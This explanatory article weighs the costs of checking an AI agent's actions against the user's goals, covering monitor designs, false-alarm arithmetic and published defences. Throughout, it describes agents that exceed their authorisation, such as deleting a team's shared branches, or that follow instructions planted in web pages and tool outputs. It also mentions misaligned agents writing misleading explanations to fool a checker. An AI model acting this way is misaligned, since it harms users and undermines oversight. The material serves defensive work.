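# The cost of checking every decision of an AI agent against its goals, and when it is worth paying

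## What a per-decision check is and where its cost comes from

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and filling in forms. Some of these actions do harm, so developers have begun to add a per-decision check, in which a second process tests an action against what the user wants before the action runs. The check uses computation and time, sometimes stops work that was fine, and misses some of what it is meant to catch. Anyone who runs agents therefore has to decide how much checking to do.

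A programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and copies of it often exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them. But the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and colleagues may still need the ones on the server. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log for *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a checker that the company built into its coding agent.

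The delete command is the action in this example. An action is one step that the agent proposes to carry out, usually by calling a tool such as a command line. The higher-level goal is what the action ought to serve. It includes the request, any limits the programmer has set ("leave the server alone"), and the developer's standing rules, such as one against destroying shared data without clear permission. The checker evaluates the action against the goal. It may be a fixed rule, a small classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a few classes) or another full language model. Engineers also call it a verifier, monitor, guardrail or reviewer.

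Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might propose that deletion. The agent may be overeager, so that it understands the request and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It may have honestly mistaken the branches for its own. It may be following a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions an attacker hid in a file or web page to divert the agent from its task. Or the model may be misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own. The checker does not need to identify the reason, since blocking the command is the right response to all four.

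### One cycle of a checked agent

When the agent proposes the delete command, the software around it holds the command back and sends it to the checker, along with enough of the conversation to establish the goal. In Anthropic's original design, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to give a wrong verdict, and the tool results because attackers plant instructions there. As a result, if the agent names a branch that the user never mentioned, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

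The checker then allows the command or blocks it. If the checker allows it, the command runs, and the agent reads the result and chooses its next action. If the checker blocks it, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and has to revise. It might delete only the local copies, or list the branches on the server and ask the programmer which to delete. Any new command is checked too. In an interactive session, a person takes part in the decision again after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

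Google's Chrome browser uses much the same loop for an agent that shops and fills in forms. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the unfiltered web page, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. If the critic vetoes an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If the planning model keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

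Builders also have to decide what happens when the checker gives no verdict because it timed out or its answer is unreadable. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when its server returns no verdict on an action, the software denies the action rather than running it unreviewed.

Both companies use blocking checks, which must finish before the action may run. An after-the-fact check happens once the action has run, so it can alert someone or stop later steps, but by then the branches are gone. OpenAI has used after-the-fact checks on coding agents inside the company. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, assigns it a severity level and alerts staff. If OpenAI shortens this delay, it could eventually check actions before they run.

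A check can also start at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents does this by default when it screens a user's request. The user waits less, but the model may already have spent tokens or run tools by the time the check flags a problem. In a companion guide, OpenAI recommends the blocking form where starting the agent is too costly or risky, and the parallel form where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. If an agent deletes something on a shared server before a parallel check finishes, the check can't prevent the deletion and works only as an after-the-fact check.

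### Catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are bad. An imaginary checker sorts them like this:

| | Checker blocks | Checker allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad actions | 8 | 2 |
| 990 harmless actions | 20 | 970 |

The catch rate, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of bad actions that the checker stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, here 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. Anthropic reports the miss rate as the false-negative rate and the false alarm rate as the false-positive rate.

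Because bad actions are rare, a low false alarm rate can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Of 1,000 actions, this checker blocks 28, and 20 of those are harmless. It judges 978 actions correctly, while a checker that allowed everything would judge 990 correctly. The checker can still be useful, because losing a branch is much worse than a needless retry. Deciding whether to use it requires estimating how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often each occurs.

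Making a checker stricter raises both rates. If it is set to block every doubtful action, it will stop more of the 10 bad actions but also more of the 990 harmless ones, so the catch rate is of little use for judging a checker without the false alarm rate.

### Four sources of cost

Anthropic introduced its checker in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and told users to expect a small effect on token consumption, cost and latency, and that it would occasionally block a harmless action. Four separate costs lie behind these effects.

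If the checker is a language model, each check adds a model call. A fixed rule, such as one that lets the agent read files, needs no call, so the number of calls depends on how many actions the rules leave for the model to check.

Each check also requires the model to read text, and providers commonly charge for that text by the token, a piece about a word long. To judge the delete command, the checker needs the programmer's request, which may be far back in the conversation. Anthropic's checker therefore receives part of the transcript with each pending action. Transcripts grow as the agent works, so a late check may read far more than an early one. If a checker rereads the whole transcript every time, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of actions.

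Blocking checks add delay because each action must wait for the checker's response. A one-second delay goes unnoticed on a single action, but adds up to nearly 17 minutes over 1,000 actions carried out one after another.

Finally, the checker can wrongly block good work. Suppose the programmer did name the branches on the server and the checker refuses anyway. The agent may lose only a few moments trying again, but at worst it takes a poorer route, interrupts someone who has to work out what happened, or gives up on the task. If people get tired of wrong refusals, they may also work around the checker, which then catches nothing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), an account of OpenAI's automated code reviewer, argues that users will bypass any defence that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

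Engineers usually express the added computation or time as overhead, a share or multiple of what the agent uses alone. An agent that needs 100,000 tokens for a job and another 20,000 for checks has a token overhead of 20%. That figure reflects wrongly blocked work only through the retries it causes. The price a customer sees may not even include the computation for checks. Anthropic stopped charging its subscribers for the checker's tokens (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), but it still has to pay for the computation itself.

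### The safety tax

All this is part of the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is everything a developer gives up to make a system safer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because it includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which he later posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Christiano used it for what he would lose by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants, when that conflicts with having the most competent AI. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had made a related argument, without the phrase, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), which claimed that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least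 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cut every corner.

Both men had the development of whole AI systems in mind, rather than the checking of a single delete command. A later post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, brought the term closer to running costs. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. Leike proposes to measure the performance tax as the extra computation a safer model needs, while in use, to match the performance of the less safe one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. (His next example is a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He puts the tax at 40%, but his definition gives 30%, since every task needs one answer anyway.) The computation that per-decision checks use fits this measure. By 2025, Trębacz and colleagues were using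 both "alignment tax" and "safety tax" in discussing a deployed code reviewer.

### What would justify a check

People who agree on every number above can still disagree about how to use them. One view is that a check is worth running only if the harm it prevents, weighted by how likely that harm is, exceeds the computation, waiting and lost work it causes. Otherwise the user should let the action run and put the money and time to better use. The other view is that quality control is a condition of running the agent at all. Yudkowsky, on the Alignment Forum copy of his page, compares this to rocketry, where "most of the cost of a rocket is having the rocket not explode". On this view, an operator who cannot afford to check a certain kind of action should not let the agent take it, and the price of a check affects the total cost of the agent but not whether to run the check.

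The two views often appear together. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each reported bug to outweigh the cost of verifying it and the damage from a false alarm, but they also write of code-generating systems that "we must check their work". They weigh costs when deciding which findings the reviewer should raise, and take the need for some review as given. Anthropic's practice is also mixed. It denies an action when its server returns no verdict, which looks like the second view, but it lets most file reads and most edits inside the working directory through without a model check. Its engineers explain the exemption for edits partly by the delay that checks would add to routine coding.

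The disagreement mattered less when a person approved each step and the agent stopped whenever that person looked away. Agents now run for hours on large tasks, sometimes overnight, when a request for approval can halt the job until someone wakes up. Even during the day, Anthropic notes, approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions, often in the middle of other work. Its engineers call the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An automatic checker spares them the prompts, but it uses computation, delays the agent and wrongly blocks some actions.

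Small error rates also add up over long runs. If the mistakes of the imaginary checker above are independent, an agent has about a 55% chance of getting through 30 harmless actions without a false alarm, and roughly a one in 400 chance of getting through 300. If every block ended the session, the agent would almost never finish a long job. Anthropic gives this as a reason for returning the refusal to the agent and letting it look for another way.

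## Deciding what the goal is and what counts as a decision

Before a checker can compare an agent's work with the goal, someone has to write the goal in a form the checker can read and choose how much of the work each check covers. This unit might be a single instruction, a tool call, a plan or the whole run. Both choices affect how much computation checking takes. A job with 200 tool calls needs 200 checks if the unit is the tool call, and a goal with ten parts requires more comparisons than a goal with one. Both choices also limit what the checker can detect. If the written goal is only "clean up old branches", the checker can't determine whether the programmer meant the branches on the server, however much computation it uses.

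### Testing each instruction against the request

The simplest written goal is a list of what the user has asked for. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a checker that compares each individual instruction with such a list. It looks for instructions that do not help with anything the user requested, rather than for harmful text. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer includes a command for assistants to give full instructions and costs for every dish. The footer looks harmless, but the user never asked for the extra text and would pay for it.

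Task Shield first uses a language model to list everything in each message of the conversation that asks for something to happen, including instructions that are only implied or sit inside other instructions. The model also rewrites questions as instructions. It deliberately lists too much rather than too little, because an instruction missing from the list would never be checked. The user's instructions go into a set, T, which serves as the written goal.

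The model then compares every other instruction with that set. Jia and colleagues define the relation ContributesTo(e, t), which holds when instruction e helps achieve user instruction t, given the conversation so far. An instruction from the agent or a tool meets the alignment condition if it contributes to at least one t in T. A conversation is aligned when every agent-level instruction, including tool calls, meets that condition.

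A yes-or-no answer turned out to be too rigid for real tasks, so the model gives each pair a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1. For the request "book a meeting room", looking up which rooms are free scores high even though it books nothing. For "share the project budget", searching recent files for a budget gets a middling score, because it is a reasonable attempt that may not find the right file. Task Shield adds up the scores for each instruction:

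C(e) = Σ c(e, t), summed over all t in T

It flags e only if the total is zero. The agent then receives feedback that names the flagged instruction, explains the risk and repeats the user's objectives. If the instruction was a tool call, the call doesn't run and the agent can revise it. If it came from a tool's output, the output still reaches the agent, with the warning attached.

A threshold of zero is lenient. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes branches on the shared server, the command would probably score well above zero because it is related to the request. Task Shield is therefore better suited to catching injected instructions, which are usually unrelated to the request, than overeager actions, which are usually related to it.

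Jia and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated travel, office, banking and Slack tasks in which tool outputs contain planted instructions. GPT-4o served as both agent and checker. Under the strongest attack, the checks cut the attacker's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 50.08% to 69.79%. Attacks on the banking tasks still succeeded 6.25% of the time. Without any attack, completion also rose, from 69.07% to 73.20%.

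Repeating the user's request to the agent, which needs none of Task Shield's extra model calls, raised task completion under attack to 67.25%, nearly as high as Task Shield did. But attackers still succeeded 27.82% of the time, so the extra calls mostly improved resistance to attack.

All of these results come from an old model, with one trial per task. Jia and colleagues say they tested only one benchmark and one family of models because model queries were expensive, and they warn that an attacker who adapts to the checker might get past it.

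### Testing each action against the request

Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a larger unit, the action, and makes one judgement for each. It needs no list of instructions. The checker reads the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps cut to a fixed length, and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as an experimental part of an open-source security toolkit.

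Meta's AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic's checker does not, because agents often state their motives openly, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Neither checker reads tool outputs directly. Reading the reasoning should help most against an agent that an attacker has fooled, and least against a misaligned agent that writes misleading explanations.

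Under Meta's prompt, the checker judges whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal other than the user's, and it gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. It passes actions that relate to the request without directly advancing it, as well as unrelated actions that have no effect, such as waiting. In one recorded case, a user wants feedback on the websites of two people, Dora and Eve. The checker lets the agent fetch Dora's site, then flags its next step, fetching a site that the user never mentioned. The first verdict took 0.86 seconds and the second took 1.49 seconds.

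On Meta's own benchmark of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of hijackings with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, using Llama 4 Maverick as the checker. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but task completion also fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, which means the checker wrongly flagged about one in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A run was flagged if any of its steps was, so each step added another chance of a false alarm.

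Chennabasappa and colleagues got the AgentDojo figures by replaying stored runs of ten models through the checker. This method probably overstates the lost work, because a live agent could find another way to complete the task after a refusal. It may also overstate the catch rate, because the researchers counted a successful attack as prevented if the checker flagged the run at any point, possibly after the damage was done.

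Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the check adds far more delay than Meta's small classifier for spotting known attack phrases, and that it needs a large model. Smaller Llama models also blocked attacks, but they stopped too much legitimate work to be of much practical use. The researchers therefore recommend the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

### How the unit sets the number of calls

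In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted Task Shield to command-line agents and counted the calls needed to check each instruction separately. Jia and colleagues had not released Task Shield's code, so Mavali's team rebuilt the checker from its published description. For a tool output with d instructions, the checker makes one call to extract them and one to score each, or 1 + d calls in total.

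The formula assumes a single user request, which was true of every task they ran. If the user has made u requests and each comparison takes its own call, the number of calls becomes 1 + d × u. Each extra request therefore adds d calls, and d is larger when the unit of decision is finer. A builder could reduce the number of calls by scoring several pairs in one call.

Task Shield originally checked user messages, the agent's messages and tool outputs. Mavali and colleagues kept only the check on tool outputs. They dropped the check on the agent's messages because it would have added two model calls to every command. The version they tested could warn an agent about instructions in a file, but it could not block a command before it ran.

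The table gives the counts for a hypothetical job with one user request, 50 commands and three instructions in each command's output.

| Unit | Model calls | What the check can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction in the tool outputs | 200 | The agent taking up a planted instruction, if it heeds the warning |
| Each instruction in the outputs, plus each command | 300 | The same, and the command itself |
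| Each command | 50 | The command |
| The plan, before work starts | 1 | A bad plan, but not a later departure from it |
| The finished run | 1 | Use of the result, but no harm done along the way |

Checking larger units costs less, but the saving is smaller than the reduction in calls because each call may have more to read. A check on one instruction may read a few lines, while a check on the finished run may read the whole transcript. A check on the whole run can also reveal that fifty sensible commands have added up to the wrong result, which checks on smaller units miss. OpenAI's internal monitor, which reviews interactions after they end, checks a unit close to the whole run.

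Checking the plan takes few resources and happens before any harm, but it works only if the agent can say in advance what it will do. Mavali and colleagues point out that long command-line jobs are exploratory, and that the agent works out its actions as it goes. An agent repairing a program, for example, does not know which file it will edit until it has found the fault.

The tool call is usually the best default unit for a blocking check, because nothing outside the conversation changes until a tool runs. Checking smaller units requires more checks without getting any closer to the point where harm could occur, and checking larger units gives up the chance to stop an individual action.

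### Serving the goal and having permission

Task Shield and AlignmentCheck both test whether an action helps with the request, not whether the user authorised it. For example, deleting branches on the server may be an effective way to clean up, and it would probably pass as a related action under Meta's prompt, but the programmer may never have agreed to it.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission for a kind of operation from approval of a specific one, for agents that use web services. OAuth, the standard by which people let one application act on their account with another, grants only the first. A bank using it can ask whether the agent may make transfers, but it cannot record that the user approved a transfer of $100 to Bob and nothing else. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because a $500 limit would let the agent pay $499 even if the user had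 told it to pay $100.

Their system, PAuth, derives the agent's permissions from the user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. A language model on Chase's server translates the request once into a symbolic description of the transfer Chase should expect, which is a payment from this user to Citi for the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot invent or alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase's software accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but stops and asks the user about any other amount or recipient.

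PAuth runs the model once per task on each server involved, and ordinary code checks every call after that. If all 50 commands in the imaginary job above went to one service, PAuth would need one model call, while AlignmentCheck needs 50. On a benchmark, PAuth authorised all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, so asking the user to approve each call would have meant many more interruptions.

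The perfect score depends on Sharma and colleagues' strong assumptions that the request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully before sending it, and that the model translates it correctly. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which a builder could reduce by having the agent restate its understanding of the task and wait for the user to confirm.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates an agent's choice from its effect. The agent is compromised if it sends a tool a request that the task does not authorise. Harm occurs only if the service also carries out that request. For example, an agent asked to summarise a report may try to delete the file because of an instruction hidden in the report, but the file survives if the agent only has permission to read it.

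To measure the difference, Hagverdiyev ran five small models through 128 scenarios with planted instructions. He saved each request a model made and submitted it unchanged under both broad and narrow permissions. The models chose an unauthorised action 2,054 times after reading the planted text. Under broad permissions, the service carried out 1,649 of these actions, and the harmful share of decisions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% depending on the model. Under narrow permissions, which listed the allowed actions and files for each task, it carried out none. The service never refused a permitted request. With the simplest narrow scheme, a request took about two milliseconds, roughly as long as with broad permissions.

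The finding of zero harm confirms only that the software worked as intended, because Hagverdiyev defines harm as carrying out a request outside the list, and the narrow permissions enforce that same list. It doesn't show that the lists were right, and he supplied the permissions for every scenario himself. The check takes so little work because a person has already decided exactly what the task allows. For an agent with varied work, making that decision may take more work than any other part of checking.

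### When the request leaves something out

Real requests are often less complete than PAuth assumes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The projects contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards.

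Their running example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, customers will pay twice. The owner needed each order charged once but did not know enough to ask for that.

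Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the project's files or running experiments. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five. Eight leading models ran the tasks with both a complete instruction and the partial one. On the first attempt, their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol's, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested that way, because the agents often stopped exploring too early and planned for only part of the task.

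The experiment tested only agents, but a checker given the same partial instruction would miss the same fault. Every step in building the retry module serves the owner's request, so Task Shield and AlignmentCheck would have no grounds to flag any of them. Checking smaller steps would not help, because the fault is in how the finished module behaves, not in any single command. To find it, someone would have to test the module against a requirement that the owner never wrote down.

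A strict checker can also make an incomplete request worse. Mavali and colleagues took 89 command-line tasks and removed a necessary detail from each request. They put the detail in a file or other material that the agent would naturally come across, next to a plausible but unrelated instruction. A good agent uses the detail and ignores the unrelated instruction. They score this as T = U × R. U is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks it can solve from a full request. R is how often it ignores the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 scored 23%, with a U of 85% but an R of only 27%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, with a U of 77% and an R of 94%.

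They then added six defences to three other agents. One of them, SIC, rewrites every tool output to remove anything that resembles an instruction. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the rate of following irrelevant instructions from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1% because SIC also removed details the agent needed. With Task Shield, the same model followed irrelevant instructions 7% of the time and still solved 33% of the tasks. The other two models did not see the same benefit. Each model judged relevance for itself, so Mavali and colleagues conclude that the check works only when the model can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones.

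These findings seem to conflict with the case for strict permission. Liu and colleagues want agents to look past the literal request, while Sharma and colleagues want them to do only what it implies. The conflict is smaller if the written goal treats results and permissions separately, letting the agent infer what the work must achieve but allowing only a narrow list of actions with outside effects. In the shop, the agent should be free to read the payment records and to write a module that never charges twice, even though the owner mentioned neither, but it should not refund customers without asking.

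### Adding more values and more people

Developers may also want a checker to enforce goals beyond a user's request, such as privacy, fairness, compliance with company policy and the interests of outsiders. The people concerned may disagree about all of these. Aran Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), studies how hard it is to reach agreement in such cases.

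In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. Their estimates for each objective must come within a small distance ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much information the agents must exchange, which rises as M or N grows. Because the bound is on communication rather than computation, it applies even if the agents have faster computers or are perfectly rational.

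The proof assumes that the agents are sincerely trying to agree, which makes agreement easier. It is also a worst-case result. For some objectives and starting beliefs, no method of exchanging messages can do better, but a group whose members already think alike may agree much sooner. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people have to choose which objectives to prioritise.

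The bound applies to agreeing on the goal, not to running the checker afterwards. It hardly matters for one programmer with a one-line request, because there are two parties and few objectives. It matters more for a company writing one set of standing rules for all its customers, because each additional value or group with a say adds work to settling them.

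## Counting the tokens, time and lost work

Once a company has settled its rules and chosen what each check covers, it can estimate what checking a run will cost. The cost consists of a share of the set-up work, the tokens the checker uses, the time the agent spends waiting, and the work lost to false alarms. These are measured in different units, so to add them up the company has to put a price on a token, a minute of waiting and an interruption. A minute of waiting matters much less in an overnight job than when a programmer is watching the screen, so two users of the same checker can arrive at very different totals.

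### Tokens

Suppose that an agent takes n actions and that each check rereads the run so far. The checker reads p tokens of policy (its instructions and the standing rules) and a record that grows by d tokens with every action. The first check reads p + d tokens, the second p + 2d, and the last p + nd. Because 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2, the total is:

Tokens read = n·p + d·n(n + 1)/2

Checking every action in a 100-action run takes 2,725,000 tokens if each check includes a 2,000-token policy and the full record so far, which grows by 500 tokens per action. The policy accounts for 200,000 of those tokens and the record for 2,525,000. Doubling the run to 200 actions raises the total to 10,450,000, nearly four times as many. In the shorter run, halving the policy's length would save less than 4% of the tokens, while halving the number each action adds to the record would save 46%.

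The biggest saving therefore comes from showing the checker less of each action. If it sees only 100 tokens per action, perhaps the command without its output, the total for 100 actions falls to 705,000 tokens. The checker then has less information to judge by, as does Anthropic's checker, which doesn't see tool outputs.

The agent also rereads its own record before each action. If it starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds the same 500 per action, it reads 2,675,000 tokens over the run. A checker that reads the full record roughly doubles the total, and one that reads the short record adds 26%.

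Prompt caching lowers the price of rereading. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. In the 100-action example, only 52,000 of the tokens the checker reads are new, counting the policy once and 500 tokens for each action. The other 2,673,000 are rereads. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for those, the total bill would equal the price of about 319,000 normal tokens, a saving of 88%. Caching also shortens the wait. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that screens an agent's requests and responses and reuses stored work, so the model processes only the newest text.

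Even with caching, the total amount of text reread grows with the square of the number of actions, and the record has to fit within what the model can take in at once. Caching gives no discount on what the checker writes. The checker usually can't share the agent's cache either, because its request begins with different instructions. If a builder keeps the record short by dropping its oldest part, the text after the policy no longer matches the stored version and loses the discount.

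The measured increase in token use varies with the checker's design. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework that writes a contract for each task and holds the agent to it, raised token use on AgentDojo from 40,692 to 55,845 per task, a factor of 1.37. It made about one extra model call per task, while many checkers make one per action. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, checks multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

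### Waiting time

If the agent waits for every check and each takes c seconds, checking n actions adds n·c seconds to the run. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) measured this delay for a small guard model that lets each action run, refuses it or asks the user. Over 277 steps from 50 test cases, a check took 1.57 seconds and the GPT-5.5 agent took 3.75 seconds per step on its own, so checking added 42% to the time. At that rate, 200 steps would take the agent 12.5 minutes, and the checks would add about five. The test cases averaged only five or six steps, though, and the guard model would have more text to process later in a long run.

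On the same hardware, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step, or 30 seconds over 200 steps, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry wrote 78 tokens on average, including a reason and any question for the user, so the person deciding doesn't have to reread the whole case. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, Safety Sentry took 1.42 seconds longer per step, or nearly five minutes over 200 steps, though they describe the difference as a fraction of a second. A builder could recover some of that time by having the software release a permitted action as soon as the model outputs its decision, which comes before the reason.

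Smaller checkers are faster but do a narrower job. Chennabasappa and colleagues timed the two versions of PromptGuard 2, Meta's classifier for known attack phrases, at 19.3 and 92.4 milliseconds for 512 tokens. The classifier has no access to the user's goal, so it can't replace a check on actions. Coded rules take almost no time. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), access rules, a filter for leaked data and an audit log together took about 0.2 milliseconds per round in a test harness, at most 0.008% of the run. In a real product, the filter and the log took a few milliseconds each, well under 0.2% of the run.

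| Checker | Time per check | What it produces | Added over 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, small | 19.3 ms | A score for attack phrases | 4 seconds |
| PromptGuard 2, large | 92.4 ms | A score for attack phrases | 18 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | A bare verdict | 30 seconds |
| StepGuard | 0.60 s | About 196 tokens | 2 minutes |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | A decision, a reason and any question | 5 minutes |

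These timings come from different set-ups, so they support only order-of-magnitude comparisons. *StepGuard* (2026), another guard model for single steps, generates more than twice as much output as Safety Sentry in less than half the time, which suggests that hardware and serving software account for much of the difference in speed.

Overhead percentages also depend on what the checking time is divided by. StepGuard's checks took 7.24% of total task time on AgentDojo, while Chen and colleagues put Safety Sentry's at 42% of the agent's own time per step. StepGuard is faster, but that explains only part of the gap. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured agents working in isolated software environments, the model's reasoning made up only 40 to 45% of task time, and the rest was spent running tools and starting the environment. If Safety Sentry's 3.75 seconds cover reasoning alone, and the same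 proportions hold, its checks would add 17 to 19% to total task time.

### Whole tasks

Timing whole tasks avoids the problem of choosing a base. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three defences on AgentDojo. The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, protects against attackers who hide instructions in tool descriptions. At each step it asks the agent's model twice for a next action, showing the model a different part of the tool list each time. It then checks whether the chosen call fits the request, and whether details such as account numbers come from the user or from earlier results. One step can therefore take four model calls, and a rejected call can lead to two rounds of replanning. The other two defences, Progent and DRIFT, generate a security policy and restrict the agent's tool calls to what the policy allows.

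| Defence | Run time, as a multiple of the unprotected agent's | Tokens without an attack, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Progent is the fastest of the three but uses far more tokens than Tool-Guard. Shi and colleagues call Tool-Guard highly efficient because it uses few tokens. A developer paying for tokens might agree, but a user might object that a travel task now takes 40 seconds instead of 12.

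The run-time multiples also combine runs with and without attacks. On banking tasks, Progent took 1.4 times as long as the unprotected agent in ordinary runs and 2.3 times as long under attack. All the timings used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the times in seconds are out of date. Tool-Guard's multiple may be less dated, because it comes largely from calling the same model more often.

Overhead that occurs once per task is proportionally larger for short tasks. *TraceGrant* lengthened the average AgentDojo task from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds, a factor of 1.32. On the ASB benchmark, where the unprotected agent needed about three model calls per task compared with six on AgentDojo, the factor was 1.41.

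A check can also save tokens by ending a bad run early. Wang and Wei (2026), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor for simulated household agents and self-driving cars that estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the run or warns the agent. The monitor makes no language-model calls. For the household agents, the calculation took 430 milliseconds, or under 50 when the results for every state were computed in advance. They report that stopping unsafe runs early saved an average of 12.05% of tokens.

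Wang and Wei give that figure while comparing ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that checks after every step, so it may be a saving over AgentSpec rather than over an unmonitored agent. It excludes the set-up, which took 30 recorded runs per household task to learn the probabilities and about 200 lines of code to describe the household setting.

A monitor that reduces tokens per run can still increase tokens per completed task. At its strictest setting, ProbGuard cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. Even if each run used 12% fewer tokens, each completed task would take about five times as many tokens as without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, completion was 47.74%, and with the same 12% reduction per run, each completed task would still take about 9% more tokens.

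### False alarms

A false alarm leads to at least one retry. In the 100-action example, one extra action makes the checker read p + d(n + 1), or 52,500, more tokens. That is about twice the size of an average check, because the retry needs its own check and also lengthens the record that later checks must read. At Safety Sentry's speeds, the retry adds about five seconds. The imaginary checker with a 2% false alarm rate would cause two such retries in 100 harmless actions, which is little extra work.

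The larger costs come when a retry isn't enough. The expected cost of a false alarm is:

r + a·h + s·w

Here r is the time the retry takes, a the chance that a person has to step in, h the time they lose to the interruption, s the chance that the run stalls for good, and w the working time lost if it does. Suppose a retry takes five seconds, one alarm in four takes three minutes of someone's time, and one in 50 stalls the run and loses an hour of work. The average false alarm then wastes about two minutes. Stalls account for more than half of that, although they are the rarest outcome.

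Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard with its checks but without its split tool list, which gives the agent another way forward. Without the list, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 72.16% to 55.67%, while the success rate of attacks stayed at 2.06%. Tool-Guard's extra planning calls make it slower, but the agent needs them to complete about one task in six.

Questions to the user can take more time than the checks. Safety Sentry produced needless questions on 5.05% of the steps it should have let through, and on 16.49% when Chen and colleagues tried it on an email service they had kept out of its training. Over 200 harmless steps, that is about 10 or 33 needless questions. If each takes a minute to answer, the user loses 10 or 33 minutes, compared with five minutes of waiting for the checker. Ordinary work may produce fewer questions, because the test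 cases included an unusually large share of risky actions.

### Average, median and worst case

*TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measured the overhead of each call beyond running the tool itself, including waiting for approval, starting the command line and passing back the result. This overhead averaged 1.11 seconds, but the median was only 0.13 seconds, and for the slowest 1% of calls it was 10 seconds or more. *TraceLab* hypothesizes that human or automatic approval explains the slow calls, but its measurements don't separate approval from the other causes.

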